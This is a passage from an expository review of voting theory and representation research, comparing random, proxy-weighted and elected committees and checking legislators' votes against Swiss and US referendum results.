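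3. The committee leaves three voters dissatisfied on each of those issues and two on each of the other seven, for a total cost of 23. Referendums cost 20.
4. All ten possible committees have the same cost, so no way of choosing the members can improve on a random draw.

The general proof builds an electorate of this kind from the minority size that is worst for random selection. It also creates a second version by reversing everyone's preferences, which leaves the distances unchanged. A rule that favours yes votes, for example, may do well in one version but does badly in the other, so a simple majority within the committee is the safest choice.

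The theorem assumes an electorate in which nobody is more representative than anyone else, so elections can still be useful when some voters are more representative. Suppose that 40% of voters always agree with the majority, and each of the other 60% disagrees with it on a random 20% of issues. Members of the first group then disagree with the average voter on 12% of issues, and members of the second on about 27%. An election based on overall agreement can select three members of the first group, who make the same decisions as a referendum and go against the average voter 12% of the time. A committee of three randomly chosen voters goes against the average voter 15% of the time.

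How well an elected committee represents voters also depends on who stands for election. When candidates in Abramowitz and Mattei's simulations were less likely than voters to support the more popular side (a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.6), every election rule did worse than a coin toss. A majority of 21 randomly chosen voters would have supported the more popular side about 83% of the time.

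Even without such a mismatch, elections may do only slightly better than random selection. When voters' preferences were set by coin toss and there were 150 issues, the elected committees sided with the majority about 60% of the time. Drawing 21 of the 501 voters at random would give about 57%, rather than 50%, because their own preferences help to determine which side is the majority. The 57% doesn't fall as the number of issues grows. A real lottery may do worse, since some of the people selected will refuse to serve.

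### Proxies on a line

Weights are most useful when agreement on one question predicts agreement on others. In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) study people whose positions lie on a line, such as how much a pension fund should save. A random sample votes, and everyone else gives their vote to a *proxy*, the sample member with the nearest position. The median position wins.

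Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the sample consists of people at 1, 3 and 6. With equal votes, the median is 3. If each voter instead makes the nearest of the three their proxy, the three have 20%, 25% and 55% of the weight. The weighted median is then 6, which is closer to the population's median of 5.

Everyone to the right of the population's median chooses either the sample member nearest to that median or someone further right, and everyone to the left chooses either that same member or someone further left. The nearest member is therefore always the weighted median, so proxies can never move the outcome further from the population's median.

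Proxies also make larger samples more valuable. Cohensius and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/K² with proxies and 1/K without them. If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are as follows.

| Sample size | Equal votes | Proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

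Proxies also help if people stay at home when their vote wouldn't change the result. With equal votes, this can leave only one voter, at one end of the line, but with proxies the outcome stays the same.

With many independent yes-or-no issues, Cohensius and colleagues find that proxy voting essentially leads to a "dictatorship of the best expert". This can still beat equal votes when the sample is small or voters disagree a great deal, because a few random members make many mistakes. In their tests on real preference data, proxies helped even more than in theory. The two-group example therefore shows that bad results are possible, but real electorates may produce better ones.

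### Counting how well members represent their followers

Pivato and Soh (2020), in *Weighted representative democracy*, propose a legislature in which each voter can choose any legislator as her representative. Soh Voutsa (2020), in *Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy*, explains that a legislator's weight is her number of supporters multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is her average probability of agreeing with them. A legislator with many supporters can therefore have a small weight if she agrees with them only slightly more often than not.

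If a legislator has 1,000 supporters and their average probability of agreeing with her is 0.8, then on a typical issue 800 agree with her and 200 don't. Her vote has a weight of 600, the surplus of supporters who agree over those who don't. With an average probability of 0.55, its weight would be only 100. Barberà and Jackson weight countries by the same kind of surplus.

Pivato and Soh prove that, as the electorate grows, the legislature's decisions almost certainly match those of a referendum, even if the number of legislators stays fixed. Soh Voutsa extends the result to decisions with more than two options.

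The proof requires two strong assumptions, that a legislator's supporters agree or disagree with her independently of one another on each issue and that referendums are rarely close. If a legislator has a million supporters and an average agreement probability of 0.8, independence means that almost exactly 80% of them must agree with her on every issue, so she could never vote for something that 60% of them oppose. Meir and colleagues note that under these assumptions even a single legislator would always match the referendum.

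The two-group example violates the independence assumption. A scattered voter agrees with the bloc on 82.8% of issues overall, but on the issues where the bloc opposes the majority, 90% of its scattered followers disagree with it at the same time. A weight based on average agreement can't correct for this, because the weight is the same on every issue.

### Moving weight from issue to issue

Abramowitz and Mattei propose *flexible representative democracy*, in which representatives' weights can change with each issue. Voters first elect representatives. On every issue, each voter has one unit of weight, which is divided equally among the representatives unless she gives it to one or more of them. If nobody reassigns her weight, the representatives have equal votes, as in an ordinary parliament. If every voter gives her weight to a representative who agrees with her, the result is the same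 as in a referendum.

In a simulation, 301 voters and 21 representatives decided 150 issues, with all preferences set by coin toss. Giving weight to the same representatives on every issue brought no visible benefit, whether voters chose their favourite, their three favourites or everyone they had approved of. Letting voters choose representatives separately for each issue helped, but only if enough voters took part.

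| Share of voters who choose on each issue | Effect on how often decisions match the majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | No visible gain |
| 30–40% | Gains begin to appear |
| 60% | About 10 percentage points higher |
| 80% | Almost 20 percentage points higher |
| 100% | Every decision matches |

Full participation worked in the simulations because, on every issue, at least one representative agreed with the majority of voters. This is almost certain with coin-toss preferences, since the chance that all 21 oppose the majority is about one in two million. In a real parliament, all the representatives might reject a popular proposal, and reassigning weight among them would not change the result.

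An active minority can also defeat a majority that would otherwise have won. Suppose voters split 60 to 40, and 12 of 21 representatives side with the 60. If all 40 minority voters give their weight to representatives who agree with them and the 60 do nothing, the majority's side has only about 34% of the weight and loses. For the majority to win, at least 37 of the 60 must also give their weight to representatives who agree with them. The minority's success may raise total benefit if its members care more about the issue. But weight used on one issue is available again on the next, whereas a storable vote can be used only once, so only the effort of taking part discourages people from doing this every time.

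Meir and colleagues write that their theorem covers this proposal. This can be true only if the weights depend on overall distances. Voters who look at the issue itself supply information that distances leave out. In the five-voter example, the two people outside the committee could correct all three of its unpopular decisions by giving their weight to the member who agrees with them. But they would have to follow every issue, which a committee is supposed to spare them.

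### Panels that choose among many options

Citizens' assemblies often choose among several policies. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) place people and options in a space and measure each person's dissatisfaction by their distance from the chosen option. A panel picks the option with the lowest total distance to its own members. The paper then divides the whole population's total distance from that option by the lowest total possible for any option.

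A fixed panel can make a poor choice even if its organisers know everyone's position. Suppose the panel members are a distance of just under 3 from option a and 3 from option b, while everyone else is almost 5 from a and 1 from b. The panel narrowly prefers a, but if it is small compared with the population, the total distance from everyone to a is close to 5 times the total distance to b. If everyone has the same chance of selection, the ratio of the total distance for the chosen option to that for the best option can't exceed 3 on average, however many options there are.

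Equal chances of selection don't guarantee a ratio close to 1. A lottery that splits the population into two fixed halves and seats one of them at random gives everyone the same chance, but its ratio can be close to 2. If every possible panel of a given size is equally likely, however, the average ratio is at most 1 + ε for panels with on the order of ε⁻² ln(m/ε) members, where m is the number of options. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a ratio of 1.1, the constants in the proof give about 12,000 members for ten options and only 15,000 for 100. These figures are cautious upper limits on the panel size needed.

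Random selection can do well on average and still produce an unrepresentative panel. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 want one option and the other 990 want another. A randomly chosen panel of ten could consist of exactly those 10 people, and its decision would have a cost ratio of 99. The chance of this is negligible, but less extreme cases are more likely.

A method called Fair Greedy Capture limits such accidents while still giving everyone an equal chance. To select ten people out of 1,000, it finds the 100 people who are most tightly clustered, draws one of them at random, sets the whole cluster aside and repeats. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every panel of at least three people selected this way has a cost ratio of at most 127. This is a weak guarantee for any particular panel, but unlike the worst case for an ordinary lottery, it doesn't get worse as the population grows.

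They compared the two methods on survey data from Austria and the United States, with panels of up to 40 people. The average ratio approached 1 quickly, and Fair Greedy Capture consistently did better than the ordinary lottery. But they calculated the distances from personal characteristics, such as sex, education and marital status in the American data, and the options were other people in the survey. Two people with the same characteristics can still want different policies, so these tests don't measure how often a panel's decisions would match people's actual preferences.

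## Checking the verdict for hidden losers and against real votes

A committee can achieve the highest possible total satisfaction and still leave most voters dissatisfied. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this problem, known as Anscombe's paradox, in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with the same electorate that Abramowitz and Mattei use, in which five voters face three issues (+ means yes and − means no).

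| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won if the majority decides each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | 1 |
| 2 | − | + | − | 1 |
| 3 | − | − | + | 1 |
| 4 | + | + | + | 3 |
| 5 | + | + | + | 3 |

Three of the five voters support each proposal, so a committee that follows the majority accepts all three. Its decisions match 9 of the 15 preferences, and no other set of decisions matches as many. Yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. If the five voters had to choose between this package of decisions and the package with the opposite decision on every issue, they would choose the opposite package by three votes to two.

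### Whether the losers have a better alternative

The committee could avoid the paradox by rejecting one proposal or all three. The table compares these options by total satisfaction and by two other ways of combining satisfaction.

| Decisions | Issues won by voters 1 to 5 | Total | Voters who win on most issues | Issues won by the worst-off voter | Mean log(1 + issues won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
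| +, +, + | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | **9** | 2 | **1** | **0.97** |
| +, +, − | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 | 8 | **4** | 0 | 0.88 |
| −, −, − | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.66 |

Rejecting only the third proposal gives four voters most of what they want, but voter 3 then loses on every proposal. The original decisions produce more total satisfaction, leave the worst-off voter better off, and do better on the logarithmic criterion. A dissatisfied majority is therefore a reason to look at how satisfaction is distributed, but it doesn't prove that the committee decided badly.

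Majority votes between packages don't settle the matter either, because they form a cycle. Accepting everything beats rejecting only the third proposal by three votes to two, since the two packages differ only on an issue that three voters support. Rejecting only the third proposal beats rejecting everything by two votes to one, with two voters indifferent, but rejecting everything beats accepting everything.

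Baharav and colleagues show that if all voters weight the issues the same way, only a package that follows the majority on every issue can be unbeaten. Any other package loses to a version that switches one of its minority decisions to the majority's choice. In the example, the package that follows the majority on every issue loses to its opposite, so every package loses to some other package.

### When the paradox cannot occur

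By Carl Wagner's rule of three-fourths (1983), the paradox cannot occur if the majorities across all issues average at least 75% of voters. In the paradox, more than half of the voters lose on more than half of the issues. More than a quarter of all preferences are then unmatched, so the average majority is below 75%.

The same reasoning applies to any committee, even one that sometimes sides with the minority. If any voters lose on most issues, their share is less than 2 × (1 − M), where M is mean satisfaction. With a mean of 0.9, fewer than 20% of voters can lose on most issues. With a mean of 0.6, the limit is 80%. In Jaworski and Skowron's simulations with five camps, mean satisfaction was no higher than about 0.72, so the limit could not rule out a majority of voters losing on most issues.

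Another test looks at how much voters disagree with one another. Baharav and colleagues cite a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that the paradox cannot occur if no two voters disagree on too many issues. A limit of √2 − 1, or about 41.4% of the issues, is enough:

1. Suppose that most voters lose on most issues although every decision follows the majority. Call them the losers and everyone else the winners.
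2. On each issue, let s be the share of the losers who oppose the decision. Averaged over all issues, s is above 1/2.
3. Where s is above 1/2, at most a share 1 − s of the winners can also oppose the decision, or its opponents would be the majority. A random loser and a random winner then disagree with probability at least s² + (1 − s)².
4. Where s is 1/2 or less, they disagree with probability at least s.
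5. Both values are at least (2√2 − 2) × s, or about 0.828 × s. Since s averages more than 1/2, a random loser and a random winner disagree on more than 41.4% of issues on average, and at least one such pair must disagree that often.

This condition is hard to meet. Two people who chose their views by coin toss would disagree on about half of the issues, and members of opposing parties may disagree on more.

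Laffond and Lainé also identified a pattern, called *single-switch*, that rules the paradox out however much people disagree. Voters' opinions fit this pattern if the issues can be ordered, with some reworded as their opposites if necessary, so that every voter's yes answers form an unbroken run at the start or the end of the list. No other package can then beat the issue-by-issue majority decisions. Baharav and colleagues give a fast way to check for the pattern, and prove that a majority of at least 75% on every issue has the same effect.

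### The cost of requiring majority support

Some bodies need majority support for a whole package of decisions, for example because members must ratify the result of a negotiation. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) measures how much this requirement can reduce voters' satisfaction. It counts a voter as supporting a package if she agrees with at least half of its decisions. Finding some package with majority support is easy, because if most voters oppose one package, they support the package that reverses every decision. It is harder to find one that also matches many preferences.

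With t issues, there is always a package with majority support that follows the majority on at least (t + 1)/2 of them, rounded up. In some electorates, no such package does better. The guarantee for nine issues is only five, but the electorates where five is the maximum have very narrow majorities. Suppose that nine voters each want a yes on only one issue, a different one for each voter, and eight others want a yes on all nine. Each proposal then has nine supporters and eight opponents. Passing all nine proposals matches 81 individual preferences, while rejecting four of them matches 77, about 5% fewer.

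Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also compare total satisfaction. For three issues, the best package with majority support always achieves at least 5/6 of the highest possible total. The worst case is a large version of the five-voter example. Slightly more than half of the voters want a yes on just one issue, with equal numbers favoring each of the three, and the rest want a yes on everything. About two-thirds of voters then support each proposal. Rejecting one proposal gives the package majority support but lowers mean satisfaction from 0.67 to 0.56.

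For more issues, the exact worst case is unknown, but it lies between these limits:

| Issues | Share of the highest total that is always achievable | Share that is not achievable in every electorate beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 999 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

With 999 issues, requiring majority support can therefore cost at least 21% of total satisfaction in some electorates, but never more than about 31%.

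The same limits apply to an election between two parties that disagree on every issue, because the winner's programme needs majority support.

### Voters who care about different issues

Losers are harder to detect when voters give issues different weights. Suppose that voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose a different one of three proposals, and voters 4 and 5 support all three. Four of the five voters support each proposal, so accepting all three matches 12 of the 15 preferences. This is 80%, which is enough for Wagner's simple rule to exclude the paradox. But if voters 1, 2 and 3 each put 60% of their weight on the proposal they oppose, the outcome matches only 40% of each one's weighted preferences, and three of the five voters are again dissatisfied.

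Baharav and colleagues extend Wagner's rule to this case by requiring that the decisions match at least 75% of the total weight. In the example they match only 64%, so a committee that uses the simple count could wrongly conclude that most voters are getting their way.

When voters weight the issues differently, a package may have to depart further from the majority's views on individual issues to win majority support. If all voters use the same weights, some package has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. With even two different sets of weights among the voters, this is no longer guaranteed, and every package with majority support may differ greatly from what the majority wants on the separate issues.

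### Swiss legislators and their voters

Real votes can show how often elected members side with the public. Switzerland is unusually suitable for this because its citizens vote in referendums on the same proposals, word for word, as their legislators. Constitutional amendments go to a referendum automatically. Citizens can also force a referendum on a new law with 50,000 signatures, or on a constitutional change of their own with 100,000.

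*Congruence of female and male legislators* (Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues, 2024) compared 47,527 votes by 777 legislators with surveys taken after 234 referendums between 1996 and 2022. Male legislators voted with the majority of men 68.6% of the time and with the majority of women 65.4% of the time. For female legislators, the figures were 64.4% and 65.4%. Once Kläy and colleagues took party membership into account, the legislator's sex made practically no difference.

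As in the simulations, match rates exaggerate differences in satisfaction. If the majority on each issue is 60% of voters, a member who decides alone and sides with that majority 66% of the time gives a mean satisfaction of only 0.532.

Chance agreement can also be well above 50%. If legislators and voters each independently accepted 75% of proposals, they would still match 62.5% of the time. It therefore helps to measure how much a legislator's vote changes with her constituents' views. Using 102 proposals from 1996 to 2008, *Quantifying Parliamentary Representation of Constituents' Preferences with Quasi-Experimental Data* (2011) estimates that legislators were 16.8 percentage points more likely to accept a proposal if their district's voters did. If voters accepted half of all proposals, that difference would imply a match rate of only 58.4%.

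Referendum results cannot show whether the same people lose every time. Three results of 60% to 40% are consistent with the five-voter example, but also with the same 60% winning every time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how the same individuals voted on several issues.

### The size of the district

The 26 Swiss cantons serve as electoral districts for both chambers of parliament. In the National Council, the larger chamber, a canton has between one and 36 seats, depending on its population. Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2012), in *District magnitude and representation of the majority's preferences*, found that members from cantons with many seats were less likely to vote with the majority of their canton's voters. They also voted against the national majority more often.

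John Carey and Simon Hix (2013) reanalysed the data in a comment on this paper. They found that members from cantons with two to six seats matched their cantons' voters more closely than members from cantons with one seat or more than six. Portmann and colleagues accepted this refinement but pointed out that disagreement with the national majority still rises steadily with the number of seats. Cantons with a few seats may do better than those with one because a second or third member gives voters someone to compare the first with. However, Portmann and colleagues found no significant difference between cantons with one and two seats in the other chamber, the Council of States.

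These figures describe individual members, but satisfaction depends on what members decide together. Stadelmann, Eichenberger and Portmann (2011), in *Parliaments as Condorcet Juries*, therefore apply the jury theorem to the members who represent the same district. For example, if 11 independent members each match the voters 62% of the time, their majority would match the voters about 80% of the time, which is better than a single member with a match rate of 66%.

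Members of the same party don't vote independently, so the real advantage should be smaller. Even so, *The law of large districts* (Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger, 2014) argues that majority decisions improve with district size, although individual match rates fall. Portmann and colleagues report a strong improvement in Switzerland. A reform based on individual match rates alone could therefore make joint decisions worse.

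### Proportional and majoritarian elections

Most members of the National Council are elected proportionally, while nearly all members of the Council of States are elected by majority vote. Both chambers represent the same cantons and vote on the same proposals, so researchers can compare the two kinds of election within one country.

In *Preference Representation and the Influence of Political Parties*, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2016) tested the common expectation that party membership matters more under proportional elections. A candidate who needs a majority of the whole canton has reason to move towards its median voter, whereas a party can win proportional seats with minority support. The Swiss votes fit this expectation. Party membership had little influence on how well members of the Council of States represented their cantons, but it mattered in the National Council.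 In *A Quasi-Natural Experiment on Electoral Rules and Political Representation*, Stadelmann, Torrens and Portmann (2019) also found that the electoral rule strongly affects how members represent their constituents.

Recent match rates are consistent with this. According to Swissinfo, an analysis with the online tool Parlameter found that agreement with voters was 66.5% in the National Council and 74.9% in the Council of States.

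Comparing individual members does not show that majoritarian elections produce better decisions. In the earlier example with camps of 40, 35 and 25 voters, a member from any camp sides with the overall majority on three of the four issues. The individual match rate is therefore 75% for both a committee drawn entirely from the largest camp and a proportional one, even though the proportional committee's decisions match the majority on all four issues and the other committee's on only three.

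### Ideology and re-election in the United States

Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, made a similar comparison in the United States, where citizens of 23 states can force a referendum on a law their legislature has passed. He compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in ten states with the referendum results in their districts, and found that they agreed 66% of the time. The legislatures as a whole did worse, since voters upheld only 18 of the 33 laws (55%).

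Matsusaka then compared each legislator's general ideology with her district's opinion on the law. Legislators voted with their district 93% of the time when the two agreed, but only 28% of the time when they conflicted. Where at least 70% of the district was on one side and the legislator had a clear ideology, the rates were 99% and 6%.

District opinion still had some influence. If a law's support in the district rose from 40% to 60%, a legislator who opposed it on ideological grounds became about 30 percentage points more likely to vote for it. But replacing a typical opponent with a typical supporter, with district opinion unchanged, made a yes vote about 50 points more likely.

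The prospect of re-election mattered much less. Legislators in closely fought districts were no more likely to follow their voters than those in safe seats, and legislators in their last permitted term behaved much like the others. Most mismatches were not misunderstandings of what voters wanted, either. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing people to hunt wolves from aircraft, by 14 votes to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House, although voters had approved a ban less than four years earlier. Voters in 29 of the 40 House districts then rejected the law.

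These results support the assumption in Skowron's model that members mainly vote according to their own views, so it matters whom voters elect. But they also show why members' votes are not independent. About 88% of the votes came from legislators whose general ideology matched their district's. Most votes against a district's preference came when its voters departed from their usual side, as when Republican districts favoured a higher minimum wage. On such an issue, many legislators from the same party go against their voters at once, so adding more of them to a committee does little to correct the error.

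### Party discipline

Party discipline usually lowers the match between members and their voters, because leaders need it only when members would otherwise vote differently. Matsusaka tested for party pressure by comparing close and lopsided votes, since leaders have more reason to intervene when the result is in doubt. Among legislators whose ideology conflicted with district opinion, the match rate fell sharply in close votes. The effect was weaker and less consistent in his statistical models, so the evidence is mixed.

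The Swiss parliament has no enforced party discipline, so its match rates are probably too high to serve as a guide to parliaments with strict discipline.

Party discipline can affect joint decisions more than individual votes. Suppose a party holds 26 of 51 seats, and 14 of its members favour a proposal that everyone else opposes. In a free vote it fails by 37 to 14. If the party requires its members to follow its internal majority, it passes by 26 to 25, although only 12 members have changed their votes. This reduces satisfaction if the 37 reflected what most voters wanted, but discipline could help if party leaders follow public opinion more closely than their members do.

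### Control of the agenda

A match rate covers only the proposals that reach a vote. If leaders can block popular proposals, the measured rate will be too high. Suppose voters care about 100 issues. The committee votes on 60 and decides as most voters want on 45 of them, so the measured rate is 75%. If most voters wanted change on the other 40 but leaders kept them all off the agenda, the true rate is only 45%.

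The bias can also make the rate too low. Leaders rarely introduce proposals that almost everybody opposes, and voters want the law left unchanged in those cases. Counting these cases as matches would raise the rate.

Swiss initiatives reduce the first problem because citizens can put a proposal to a vote against parliament's wishes. Matsusaka's sample lacks this safeguard. It contains only laws that legislatures passed, so a popular bill that never passed cannot be counted as a failure.

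### Deliberation and persuasion

Members who debate an issue may change their minds before voters have heard the same arguments. If voters still haven't heard them by the referendum, the measured match is lower, even if the arguments would have convinced them. In Switzerland, the referendum takes place an average of 256 days after the parliamentary vote, which gives voters time to hear the arguments. It also gives opinions time to change for unrelated reasons, which pushes match rates towards 50%.

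Representatives can also persuade voters, which raises the match rate. *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues, 2026) studies close National Council races in which the last candidate to win a seat and the first to miss one held opposing positions on a later referendum. Chance largely decides who wins such races, so cantons that narrowly elected a supporter should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected an opponent. Across 263 referendums from 1996 to 2026, electing the supporter raised the canton's yes share by about 8.7 percentage points.

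An effect of this size can make the winner agree with the majority whoever wins. Suppose 47% of a canton would vote yes if the opponent won the seat, but the share might rise to about 56% if the supporter won. Either winner would match the majority, although the canton's voters were the same at the time of the election.

The estimate applies to close races and may not hold for other seats. The effect was strongest where voters had few other sources of information, which suggests they use their representatives' positions as a guide to complicated proposals. The higher match rate reflects a real improvement if this guidance helps voters recognise what they would want with full information, but it overstates how well the committee serves them if the guidance is misleading.

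### Referendums on contested issues

People who challenge a law usually think the legislature has made a mistake, so referendums on challenged laws tend to understate how often legislators' decisions match voters' preferences. Matsusaka therefore regards his 66% as a likely lower limit. If 5% of laws are challenged, and legislators match their voters on 66% of those and 90% of the rest, the overall rate is about 89%.

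Matsusaka tries to gauge the bias by comparing laws that voters upheld, which he considers closer to normal laws, with laws they repealed. The match rate was 79.6% for the upheld laws and 48.8% for the repealed ones. But the comparison is partly circular. A majority of legislators had voted for every law in the sample, so the match rate was bound to be higher for laws that voters also supported.

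The bias is probably smaller in Switzerland, where constitutional amendments go to a referendum whether or not anyone objects. But contested issues are more useful for comparing election rules, because almost any committee would decide the uncontested ones the same way. Including uncontested issues raises every committee's score and makes the differences harder to see.
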